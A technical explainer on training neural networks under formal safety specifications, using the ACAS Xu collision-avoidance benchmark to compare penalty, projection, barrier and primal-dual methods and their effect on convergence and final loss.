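# Enforcing safety constraints during neural network training, and the cost to convergence and final loss

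## What it means to keep a network safe throughout training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would lower that error, makes the changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. This procedure doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on inputs outside those examples, which is a serious problem if the network steers an aircraft. Formal verification is one way to address this. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a safety specification, a formal statement of what the network must do for every input in a stated set. Engineers mostly run verifiers after training. A smaller body of research runs the verifier during training and uses its result to change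 the weights, the loss or the course of training.

In *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training* (2023), Kheterpal and Jeannin asked whether a network that has to stay safe during training can still learn, or whether gradient descent stays stuck near its starting weights because every useful step would break the specification.

The loss forms a landscape over the weights, with many valleys and ridges. Standard optimisers escape poor valleys partly through momentum, a running average of past steps that keeps the weights moving where the local slope alone would stop them. If every set of weights along the way must satisfy the specification, training may explore only a small part of this landscape. But if safety is left until the end and a verifier finds a counterexample (an input on which the network violates the specification), developers have to retrain the network,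 with no guarantee that retraining will remove that counterexample or avoid creating new ones.

### The proposal

Kheterpal and Jeannin propose to compare three methods. One, the *unsafety penalty*, adds to the loss a measure of how far the network's behaviour lies from regions that earlier work verified as safe, so that gradient descent reduces the violation along with the error. The practical obstacle is that the penalty must be differentiable, because training needs its gradient with respect to every weight. They propose building a simple verifier inside TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and running it each time the program computes the loss.

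The *exploration budget* lets the network be unsafe for a set number of training steps. After the budget runs out, any violation sends training back to the last safe weights. The budget has been compared to the temperature in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many bad moves early on and fewer later.

*Direct modification* uses the verifier's intermediate results. Many verifiers pass the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a set that contains every possible output. Kheterpal and Jeannin want to adjust the weights of the final hidden layer until that output set lies entirely inside the safe range. Restricting the change to a single layer keeps the computation manageable. Changing weights anywhere in the network so that a property holds is NP-complete in the worst case (a term explained below), while changing only the last layer reduces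 to a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The proposal names two existing tools that provably correct weights in this way, PRDNN and APRNN.

Both the exploration budget and direct modification change weights outside the optimiser's update rule, so the stored momentum still reflects the path to the old weights. Kheterpal and Jeannin plan to run the exploration budget with and without resetting the momentum. For direct modification, they consider tying the learning rate to the size of the correction, with a higher rate after a large shift.

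They name three things to measure: how much the loss differs from that of a network trained without constraints, the number or share of properties the verifier certifies, and the extra training time, probably in wall-clock time.

Kheterpal and Jeannin's paper contains no results. They describe the experiments as still in progress and the exact metrics as uncertain, and neither appears to have published an outcome since. The nearest thing to a follow-up on the same benchmark is Muraro's *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a University of Padua thesis from 2024/2025. Muraro alternates training with verification and claims in the abstract to produce certified networks with no effect on classification accuracy. The original question, as Kheterpal and Jeannin posed it, is therefore still open, and most of the evidence has to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

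### ACAS Xu, the benchmark

Kheterpal and Jeannin worked on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its decision logic is a lookup table that ranks 5 actions in each of 120 million states. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how such tables are made. Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process (a model with states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next), divide the states into a grid, and use dynamic programming to compute a score for each action in each state. The system then picks the action with the best score.

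The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and certified avionics hardware has little memory. A neural network that approximates the scores needs about a thousandth of the space. In a notional system with vertical manoeuvres that Julian and Kochenderfer built for study, nine small networks cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and gave the correct advisory 94.9% of the time, which leaves about 5% of cases to examine through verification.

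The standard ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists the five inputs of each: the distance and the angle from the aircraft to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the two speeds. The five outputs score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each network has 300 ReLU units, in six hidden layers of 50. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

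The specifications are equally concrete. For instance, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that certain networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. The benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) has ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. Networks don't reliably satisfy these properties after ordinary training. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) cites an earlier count in which 9 of the 45 networks were safe after standard training.

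"Safe" here means only that the network meets its specification. Julian and Kochenderfer call the ACAS Xu properties sanity checks, since each concerns the advisory at one moment and none guarantees that two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter. Kheterpal and Jeannin mention later work that found the networks unsafe in a closed loop with moving aircraft. This matters less for measuring how much constraints worsen convergence and final loss than for certifying a real aircraft. The benchmark has small networks, exact specifications and a known target, so a gap in loss has a definite meaning.

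### Safe weights and provably safe weights

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, $f_\theta$ for the function that the network computes, $L(\theta)$ for the loss, $X$ for the inputs that the specification covers and $Y$ for the outputs that it allows. Safe training is then the problem

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x) \in Y \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

This condition is difficult to check because it must hold for every input in $X$. On ACAS Xu, $X$ is a continuous region of distances, angles and speeds, so the condition amounts to infinitely many constraints, and passing a finite set of tests cannot prove that they all hold.

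The *safe set* $S$ consists of all weight vectors that satisfy the constraint. The *certified set* $C$ is the part of $S$ that a given verifier can prove safe. A verifier is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe network safe. It is *complete* if it can prove every safe network safe, given enough time. With a verifier that is both, $C$ equals $S$; with one that is sound but incomplete, $C$ is smaller, and a network outside it may still be perfectly safe. (An unsound verifier is of no use for guarantees, so all the methods that matter here start from soundness and differ in how much completeness they give up.)

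Since a smaller set can't contain a better minimum,

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \ \le\ \min_{\theta \in S} L(\theta) \ \le\ \min_{\theta \in C} L(\theta).$$

The gap in loss between the unconstrained minimum and the safe minimum comes from the specification itself. Any further gap up to the certified minimum comes from the verifier being incomplete. Training can add a third gap, because gradient descent that has to stay inside a set may never reach the best point of that set. For example, the set may consist of separate pieces, and training may have started in the wrong one. The loss gap that Kheterpal and Jeannin want to measure would combine all three.

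On ACAS Xu, the specification itself might add almost no loss. If the lookup table has the required properties, a network that copied it exactly would be safe at zero loss. The verifier and the training method can still add loss, and there is a hint that they do. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* compares its own method with ART, an earlier approach that builds safety into training. ART made all 45 networks safe but lowered accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points, even on the 9 that were safe to begin with. Those 9 had been safe at their original accuracy, so the drop must come from how ART trains rather than from the specification.

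### Why exact verification is expensive

A complete verifier would make $C$ equal to $S$ and remove one of these drawbacks, but it can take too long to run. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm settles the question quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

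The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs 0). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and the search for a counterexample is a linear program. But as Katz and colleagues point out, a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of states. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Their solver, Reluplex, puts off choosing between active and inactive for as long as it can. In practice it never has to choose for many ReLUs, which shrinks the search enough to make networks of this size manageable, though the worst case is still $2^n$ combinations.

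Katz and colleagues also gave an early proof of NP-completeness, but it had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show that a computer can check an answer quickly, Katz and colleagues guessed a bad input and ran the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they didn't show that the guess would have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each ReLU uses. This leaves a linear program, and if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with a short description.

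For the opposite direction, that the problem really is hard, the proof turns a logical formula into a network. A clause with three terms becomes $1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. Asking whether some input brings the sum to the number of clauses then amounts to asking whether some assignment makes the formula true, a classic hard problem. (The delicate part is making real-valued inputs behave like 0 and 1; the original proof slipped there as well.)

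Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even for simple networks, including those with one hidden layer and a single output, and those whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). It becomes easy when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, but that doesn't help anyone who wants larger networks.

A verifier that takes hours may be acceptable for a finished network, but inside a training loop it would have to run thousands of times. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, say this is why verification usually waits until training is over. Researchers who want to verify during training generally accept a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete.

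### Interval bounds, worked by hand

The simplest such verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with a lower and an upper bound for each input and passes them through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes $z = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$, where each $h_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The smallest possible $z$ uses $l_i$ wherever $w_i$ is positive and $u_i$ wherever it is negative, and the largest uses the reverse. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so an interval $[l, u]$ becomes $[\mathrm{relu}(l), \mathrm{relu}(u)]$. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, and it is sound because the true output always lies within the final interval.

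Consider a network with one input and two identical hidden units,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x), \qquad x \in [0,1].$$

The two hidden units always have the same value, so their difference, which is the output, is 0 for every $x$. IBP gives each unit the interval $[0,1]$. It then computes the lower bound of the output as the smallest value of one unit minus the largest value of the other, $0 - 1 = -1$, and the upper bound as $1 - 0 = 1$. The resulting interval, $[-1, 1]$, is too wide because IBP doesn't track that the units are equal, so it includes the impossible case where one is 0 and the other is 1. If the specification requires an output between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$, this network is safe but fails the check.

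Extra computation recovers some of the lost precision. Running IBP separately on $[0, \frac12]$ and $[\frac12, 1]$ returns $[-\frac12, \frac12]$ for each half, which is tight enough for the proof to succeed. With $k$ equal pieces, the bound is $[-1/k, 1/k]$, which approaches 0 as $k$ grows but never reaches it. Splitting takes little computation in one dimension, but with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, ten pieces per input already make 100,000 boxes.

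Now suppose the output weights are trainable, so that $f(x) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - b\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ with $a$ and $b$ not negative. On $[0,1]$ this equals $(a-b)x$, and the network is safe whenever $a$ and $b$ differ by at most $\frac12$. In the $(a,b)$ plane, the safe set is an infinite diagonal strip. IBP (without splitting) returns the bounds $[-b, a]$, so the certified set is only the small square at the lower end of the strip where both $a$ and $b$ are at most $\frac12$. The weights $a = b = 2$ are safe, since they compute the constant 0, but they lie well outside the certified square.

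The square still contains every slope that the strip contains, so in this example the incomplete verifier does not increase the final loss. It only restricts the values the weights can take during training. For larger networks, there is no guarantee that the final loss will be unaffected.

The same effect occurs in practice. The verification tool in *NNV* (2020) can classify an ACAS Xu network as safe, unsafe or unknown, and "unknown" can result from conservative bounds alone. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a wheeled vehicle around two obstacles. The vehicle missed both in every trajectory they sampled, but the computed bounds on its position were so loose that they overlapped an obstacle. Proving the controller safe would have needed a verifier that used more computation. They also trained two controllers that behaved almost identically, one with a loss that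 strongly rewarded tight bounds and one with a loss that rewarded them weakly. The first controller's bounds were much tighter. Whether a fast verifier can certify a network therefore depends on its training as well as its behavior.

### Penalty, projection and Lagrange multiplier

Optimisation theory has three standard ways to handle a constraint, and most of the methods in this field are versions of them. The example above shows how they differ. Let the slope be $s = a - b$, and suppose that a slope of 1 fits the data best, with loss $L(s) = (s-1)^2$. The specification requires $s \le \frac12$, so the best safe slope is $\frac12$, and the minimum loss rises from 0 to $\frac14$.

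A *penalty* is a term added to the loss that grows with the violation but does not forbid it. With the penalty $\lambda \max(0, s - \frac12)^2$, the minimum lies at $s = 0.75$ for $\lambda = 1$, at 0.55 for $\lambda = 9$ and at 0.505 for $\lambda = 99$. The violation shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never disappears. In this example, a penalty proportional to the violation puts the minimum exactly at $\frac12$ once its weight reaches 1, but for a real network nobody knows that threshold in advance. Chaudhury and colleagues, whose method relies on penalties, acknowledge that the resulting system may fail to meet its specification.

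*Projection* takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest point of an allowed set. From a slope of $s = 0.4$, a gradient step with step size 0.25 leads to 0.7, and projection brings the slope back to 0.5. Every iterate (the weights after each completed update) is then safe. On a real network, finding the nearest safe point is hard. Projection leaves weights unchanged only if they are already safe, so a program that could project onto the safe set could also decide whether a network is safe, which is NP-hard. Practical methods instead project onto a simpler region inside the safe set.

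A *Lagrange multiplier* is a weight on the constraint violation that the algorithm adjusts during training. The algorithm minimises $L(s) + \mu(s - \frac12)$, raises $\mu$ if the slope is still above $\frac12$ or lowers it (never below 0) if the slope is below $\frac12$, and repeats. If $\mu$ starts at 0 and rises each time by the size of the violation, the slopes are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on towards $\frac12$, while $\mu$ climbs towards 1. The slopes converge to the correct value, but every slope along the way is unsafe. If the specification allowed a slightly larger slope, the best loss would fall by about the final value of $\mu$ times the increase in the allowed slope.

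How fast any of these procedures converges on a real network is a question for optimisation theory.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A training method can offer no guarantee, a guarantee for the final network only, or a guarantee for every iterate.

Penalties alone do not guarantee that the network is safe, and neither do multipliers when training stops after a finite number of steps. The network may well be safe anyway, and a verifier may be able to confirm this after training. If the check fails, the network is unsafe, or at least not proven safe.

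To guarantee that the final network is safe, training must never return uncertified weights. The exploration budget can ensure this, because training can fall back on the last weights that passed the check, as long as at least one earlier network passed. Such a network may not exist, since 36 of the 45 standard ACAS Xu networks were unsafe after ordinary training. Kheterpal and Jeannin also warn that training under their penalty or their budget may end early or without a correct network.

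To guarantee that every iterate is safe, training has to start from certified weights, and each update has to end at certified weights. Projection onto a certified region does this. Direct modification would too, if the program applied it after every gradient step and the correction always succeeded. The user can then stop training at any moment and have a safe network.

Whether a safety guarantee for every iterate is worth having depends on whether the network is used while it learns. Networks that compress the ACAS Xu table are trained on the ground and don't fly until training is finished, so a guarantee for the final network is enough. A robot that keeps learning while it moves among people acts on every iterate, so each one has to be safe. Experiments with one guarantee also don't show how much the other would slow convergence or raise the final loss. A method that certifies only the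 final network can pass through unsafe parameters to reach a lower loss, so it may have little effect on training even where keeping every iterate safe has a large one.

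## What theory says about descent inside a safe set

Let $\theta_T$ be the weights that training returns, and suppose that the verifier has certified them. Their loss exceeds the lowest loss that any weights could reach by the sum of three terms:

$$L(\theta_T) - \min_\theta L(\theta) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{S} L - \min_\theta L}_{\text{specification cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{\min_{C} L - \min_{S} L}_{\text{verifier cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(\theta_T) - \min_{C} L}_{\text{path cost}}.$$

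These gaps come from the specification, from an incomplete verifier and from training itself, and none can be negative. In the earlier example with a best slope of 1 and a limit of $\frac12$, the whole gap of $\frac14$ came from the specification.

Researchers can't measure these terms separately, because nobody can compute the three minima for a real network. Instead, they compare the safe network with one trained without constraints, which has its own path cost. The measured difference is therefore the sum of the three terms minus the path cost of the unconstrained run. It can be negative if the constraint happens to lead training to a region of lower loss.

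### A safe set with a gap

Consider a network with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $(\theta+1)^2$. Training starts at $\theta = 1$, and weights with $|\theta| < 0.3$ are unsafe. The best weight, $-1$, is safe and has loss 0, so the specification does not raise the minimum loss. A complete verifier does not raise it either.

The gradient is $2(\theta+1)$, so a step of size 0.1 moves $\theta$ to $0.8\,\theta - 0.2$. Projected descent goes from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.28, which is unsafe, so projection moves $\theta$ back to 0.3. The next gradient step leads to 0.04, and the nearest safe weight is again 0.3, so the run stays there.

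| Run | Weights visited | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Projected, step size 0.1 | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, … | 1.69 |
| Unconstrained, step size 0.1 | 1, 0.6, 0.28, 0.024, −0.181, −0.345, … towards −1 | 0 |
| Projected, step size 0.2 | 1, 0.3, −0.3, −0.58, … towards −1 | 0 |
| Projected, step size 0.1, verifier certifies only weights at least 0.5 from zero | 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, … | 2.25 |

Unconstrained descent crosses the gap with three unsafe iterates, so an exploration budget of three unsafe steps is enough to reach the optimum. A budget of two is worse than projection. After both steps the weight is still unsafe, at −0.181, so training returns to its last safe weight, 0.6, where the loss is 2.56, and can never leave it.

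Projected descent with step size 0.2 also crosses the unsafe region. The gradient step from 0.3 moves the weight to −0.22, where the nearest safe weight is −0.3, on the far side. Momentum can have the same effect. With step size 0.1 and a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the second step moves the weight to −0.08, projection moves it to −0.3, and the run eventually settles at −1. The optimiser's settings therefore determine whether the constraint adds 1.69 to the final loss or nothing.

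In the three-term split, the verifier cost can be small even when a loose verifier raises the final loss, as the last row of the table shows. A verifier that certifies only $|\theta| \ge 0.5$ raises the final loss from 1.69 to 2.25, but the verifier cost is 0 because the verifier can certify the optimum at −1. The split counts all of the loss as path cost. The difference is larger at a step size of 0.15, where projected descent crosses the true gap and reaches a loss of 0. With the loose verifier, the gap is too wide to cross, and descent stops at 2.25.

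A one-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because any unsafe interval cuts the line in two. In a version with two weights, the loss is $(\theta_1+1)^2 + \theta_2^2$ and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 0.3 around the origin. Projected descent from $(1, 0)$ runs straight into the disc and stalls at $(0.3, 0)$, as before. From $(1, 0.01)$, it slides around the edge, clears the disc after four projections and continues to the optimum. In many dimensions, an unsafe region is a lasting obstacle only if it forms a wall, or a pocket that the gradient points into. Convergence theorems don't establish whether the safe set of an ACAS Xu network has walls or pockets.

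### Convergence on a convex set

For non-convex losses, convergence theorems mostly concern *stationary points*. Without constraints, these are points where the gradient is zero. For descent inside a convex set $K$, the corresponding quantity is the gradient mapping,

$$G(\theta) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\theta - P_K\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P_K$ is projection onto $K$. It measures how far a projected step moves the weights, divided by the step size. Where the boundary doesn't interfere, $G$ equals the gradient, and $G$ is zero exactly where a projected step leaves the weights in place.

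Suppose that the loss is $\beta$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and take $\eta = 1/\beta$. Deng, Boob and Lan (2022), in *Level Constrained First Order Methods for Function Constrained Optimization*, prove an inequality that for a plain convex set reduces to

$$L(\theta_{k+1}) \le L(\theta_k) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\|G(\theta_k)\|^2 .$$

Each step lowers the loss by an amount that depends on how far the weights are from stationary. Since the total decrease can't exceed the distance from the starting loss to the minimum, adding up $T$ steps gives

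$$\min_{k<T} \|G(\theta_k)\|^2 \le \frac{2\beta\,\big(L(\theta_0) - \min_K L\big)}{T}.$$

Unconstrained descent satisfies the same bound, with the gradient in place of $G$ and the overall minimum in place of the minimum over $K$. In both cases, bringing the norm below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect slower convergence per step on a convex set, such as a certified box. The constraint can affect only the loss at the point where training converges, or the computing time for each step.

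### Projection onto a non-convex set

The conclusion is considerably weaker for non-convex sets. Olikier and Waldspurger (2024), in *Projected gradient descent accumulates at Bouligand stationary points*, study projected descent on any closed set. They note that finding a global minimum is intractable in general, and that even an approximate local minimum cannot always be found in polynomial time unless P = NP. The remaining goal is to reach a stationary point, and on a non-convex set there are several definitions of stationarity, some stronger than others.

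Earlier work had shown that the limit points of projected descent satisfy Mordukhovich stationarity, a weak condition that can hold at a corner of the set even when an allowed direction still lowers the loss. Olikier and Waldspurger prove that the limit points satisfy the stronger condition of Bouligand stationarity, which means that no direction that stays within the set lowers the loss to first order. If the gradient is also locally Lipschitz, the limit points are proximally stationary, which means that for some positive step size a projected step returns to the same point. These are the strongest stationarity properties one can expect for this problem. The theorem does not give a convergence rate.

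The weight 0.3 in the worked example passes all of these tests. A projected step from there returns to 0.3 for every step size up to $0.3/2.6 \approx 0.115$, which is why the run with step size 0.1 stalled and the run with 0.2 did not. The theorem holds for both the run that ends at loss 1.69 and the run that ends at loss 0. A stronger notion of stationarity could not distinguish between them either, because 0.3 is a true local minimum of the loss within the safe set.

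### Methods that keep every iterate feasible

Projection is practical only when a program can compute the nearest point in the safe set. A verifier more often supplies a number for each property, such as the amount by which the output bound exceeds its limit. The constraints are then $g_i(\theta) \le 0$ for $i = 1, \dots, m$, where the functions $g_i$ are usually non-convex.

The level-constrained method of Deng and colleagues handles such constraints while staying inside the feasible set, the set of weights that satisfy them all. At each step it replaces $g_i$ with its tangent at the current weights plus a quadratic term large enough that the replacement never falls below $g_i$. Any weights that satisfy the replacement constraint therefore also satisfy the true one. The replacement is convex, so the method can minimise a similar approximation of the loss subject to it. The method keeps every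 iterate strictly feasible by starting with limits stricter than those in the specification and relaxing them gradually. In one schedule, the limits have moved $k/(k+1)$ of the way to their true values after $k$ steps.

Under constraints, the counterpart of a stationary point is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point. At a KKT point, the gradient of the loss plus the constraint gradients, each multiplied by its Lagrange multiplier, equals zero, and any constraint that is not at its limit has a multiplier of zero. Deng and colleagues prove that the squared norm of this sum falls in proportion to $1/T$, as the squared gradient norm does in unconstrained descent. *Uniformly Optimal and Parameter-free First-order Methods for Convex and Function-constrained Optimization* (2024) describes this rate as optimal for smooth non-convex problems. With noisy gradients, the method needs as many samples as ordinary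 stochastic gradient descent, up to constants.

However, the bound also depends on constants through the factor $(\beta_0 + B\|\beta\|)^2$, where $\beta_0$ is the smoothness of the loss, $\|\beta\|$ is the combined smoothness of the constraints, and $B$ is an upper limit on the multipliers. If $B\|\beta\|$ is nine times $\beta_0$, the bound allows a hundred times as many steps as it would with $B = 0$. The method does not need a value for $B$, but nobody can say beforehand how large it is. When Deng and colleagues compare their method with others, they assume $B$ is of similar size for all of them.

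If the safe set has gaps, this method can never leave the connected piece in which it started. Each replacement problem has a convex feasible set that contains the current weights and only safe weights, so the straight line from one iterate to the next is safe along its whole length. In the worked example, the method would end at 0.3 with loss 1.69 whatever its settings, while plain projection might jump across the gap.

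The same holds for the *log barrier* of Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They minimise

$$L(\theta) - \mu \sum_{i=1}^m \log\big(-g_i(\theta)\big),$$

in which the added term grows without limit as the weights approach the boundary. The step size shrinks near the boundary, so that no step uses up more than half of the remaining room in any constraint. On the right-hand piece of the worked example, with $\mu = 0.1$, the minimum of this function lies at about 0.337, a little short of the boundary, with loss 1.79. A smaller $\mu$ would bring it closer to 0.3.

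Usmanova and colleagues designed their method for noisy measurements, such as the temperature of a machine that must not overheat while its operator tunes it. Its iterates are safe with high probability rather than certainty. The method reaches an approximate KKT point in the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps, but it needs $1/\varepsilon^4$ measurements per step to control the noise near the boundary, for a total of $1/\varepsilon^7$. Unconstrained stochastic descent has a worst-case lower bound of $1/\varepsilon^4$, so they attribute the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^3$ to the safety requirement, which is a factor of a thousand at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The comparison applies only partly to verifiers, because a verifier computes its bound exactly and doesn't have to average out noise.

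If the verifier returns a number but no gradient, the training program must estimate gradients by comparing the verifier's output at nearby weight settings. This raises the total by a further factor of $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of weights and biases. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 of them, so $d^2$ is about 180 million.

The number of constraints, $m$, matters even more. The proof requires the iterates to stay at least $c\mu$ from the boundary, where $c$ shrinks exponentially with $m$. With ten constraints, $c$ is at best about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, and the bound on the number of steps grows at least as fast as $1/c$. Real runs may do far better than this worst-case bound. But a safety specification has infinitely many constraints, unless a verifier condenses them into a few numbers.

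### Primal-dual methods

Primal-dual methods adjust the weights and the Lagrange multipliers together. Usmanova and colleagues class them as infeasible methods because their iterates can violate the constraints, as every slope did in the earlier multiplier example. A well-studied example is ConEx, a constraint extrapolation method from *Stochastic First-order Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2019). For a non-convex problem, an outer loop adds a quadratic term that makes each subproblem convex, and ConEx solves each one approximately.

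Deng and colleagues define accuracy as a squared norm below $\varepsilon$, while Usmanova and colleagues require the norm itself to be below $\varepsilon$. The table below uses the norm throughout and leaves out constants and noise.

| Method | Are the iterates safe? | What the constraints must satisfy | Order of gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained descent | Not necessarily | No constraints | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
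| Projection | Yes | Convex set, cheap projection | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Level-constrained | Yes | Smooth functions, regular boundary, strictly safe start | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Log barrier | With high probability | As above, with regularity also near the boundary | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Proximal point with ConEx | Not necessarily | Strong feasibility | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |

Methods that allow unsafe iterates have no advantage in these convergence rates. The level-constrained method keeps every iterate safe and needs fewer gradient steps, in order of magnitude, than the ConEx approach. Some penalty methods, whose iterates may be unsafe, match its rate. Deng and colleagues caution that the methods solve different subproblems, so gradient counts alone don't measure the total computation. If keeping every iterate safe makes training worse, these theorems suggest that it does so by raising the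 final loss, which none of them bounds for a non-convex problem.

### Where ReLU networks break the assumptions

The safe set of even a tiny ReLU network need not be convex. Take $f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x)$ and require $f(1) \ge 0.9$. Setting $v_1 = w_1 = 1$ and the other two weights to 0 gives $f(1) = 1$, and swapping the hidden units gives the same output. Halfway between these two settings, all four weights are $\frac12$ and $f(1) = \frac12$, which is unsafe. Hidden units can be swapped in any network of this kind without changing its output, so the problem is general.

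This safe set is not convex, but a path inside it connects the two networks. The path raises $w_2$ to 1 while $v_2$ is 0, then gradually shifts the output weight from $v_1$ to $v_2$, then lowers $w_1$ to 0. The network computes the same function throughout. A straight line through unsafe weights therefore doesn't prove that the safe set has separate pieces, and with many weights there are many paths around the unsafe region. Gradient descent might not find such a path, because the loss is flat along it.

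Both feasible methods assume that each constraint is smooth enough to have a quadratic upper bound, but a ReLU puts kinks in the network's output as the weights change. Just past a kink, the constraint can rise faster than any fixed quadratic allows, and the guarantees of safety and convergence rate no longer hold. Smooth activation functions would remove these kinks, and Usmanova and colleagues note that one can estimate the smoothness constants of such networks. But taking the worst case over all inputs, as a verifier does, introduces other kinks.

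*Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) presents an earlier version of the log barrier that allows non-smooth constraints but needs more measurements, about $d^3/\varepsilon^9$ instead of $d^2/\varepsilon^7$. Deng and colleagues also extend their method to constraints with kinks, provided the constraints have a structure that permits a smooth approximation. It isn't obvious that the output of a deep ReLU network has such a structure. A training program can restore safety by having the verifier check each proposed step and shortening the step until it passes. The convergence theorem doesn't cover that procedure, and the steps may shrink toward zero.

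Kinks also make it hard to recognise a stationary point. There are several ways to extend "the gradient is zero" to a function with kinks. *Fréchet stationarity* means that no direction lowers the function to first order. *Clarke stationarity* only requires some average of the nearby gradients to be zero, so the peak of $-|x|$ counts as stationary even though the function falls on both sides.

*Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that testing for Fréchet stationarity, even approximately, is co-NP-hard for the losses of these networks. (A problem is co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers a computer can check quickly.) *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) covers functions made of flat pieces joined at kinks, and shows that testing for approximate Clarke stationarity is NP-hard and testing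 for local minimality is co-NP-hard. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) treats the number of dimensions as the source of the difficulty. These are worst-case results about points on kinks. Where the loss is differentiable, a program can test for stationarity by computing the gradient. But a training run that has stopped moving on a kink may not be at a stationary point in any useful sense, and there may be no quick way to tell.

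**Regularity of the boundary.** Deng and colleagues assume the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification at every feasible point, which requires a direction that moves the weights away from all the constraints they currently touch. Usmanova and colleagues also require a similar direction near the boundary. An inactive ReLU can violate this condition. Let $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$ on $[0,1]$, with the requirement $f(x) \le 0$. At $w = -1$ the output is 0 for every input, which is exactly the limit, and small changes in $v$ or $w$ don't change it. No direction leads to the interior, so the argument that keeps the multipliers bounded no longer applies.

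Both feasible methods must start strictly inside the safe set. Ordinary training left most of the ACAS Xu networks unsafe, so a user would usually need another way to find a starting point.

### How often unconstrained training is unsafe

The alternative to staying inside the safe set is to let training run freely and hope that it is rarely unsafe. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, bounds the probability that it is. He models stochastic gradient descent as Langevin dynamics, a continuous-time process in which the weights follow the negative gradient and receive random kicks:

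$$d\theta_t = -\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt + \sigma\, dW_t .$$

Here $W_t$ is Brownian motion and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. If training goes on long enough, the weights settle into an equilibrium distribution with density proportional to $e^{-2L(\theta)/\sigma^2}$, which favours low loss. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the weights are unsafe at time $t$, and $p_\infty$ for the same probability at equilibrium. If the curvature of the loss is at least $m > 0$ in every direction, then

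$$p_t \;\le\; p_\infty + \sqrt{\chi_0^2\, p_\infty}\; e^{-mt},$$

where $\chi_0^2$ measures how far the distribution of the starting weights is from equilibrium.

The second term starts large and then shrinks. After a burn-in of length $\frac{1}{2m}\log(\chi_0^2/p_\infty)$, the probability is at most $2p_\infty$. Over $n$ later checks of the weights, the expected number of unsafe results is therefore at most $2np_\infty$. With $p_\infty = 10^{-6}$ and 10,000 checks, that is 0.02. During the burn-in, the bound can exceed 1 and so rule out nothing. The burn-in grows in proportion to the number of weights, so for a large network it may cover much of training.

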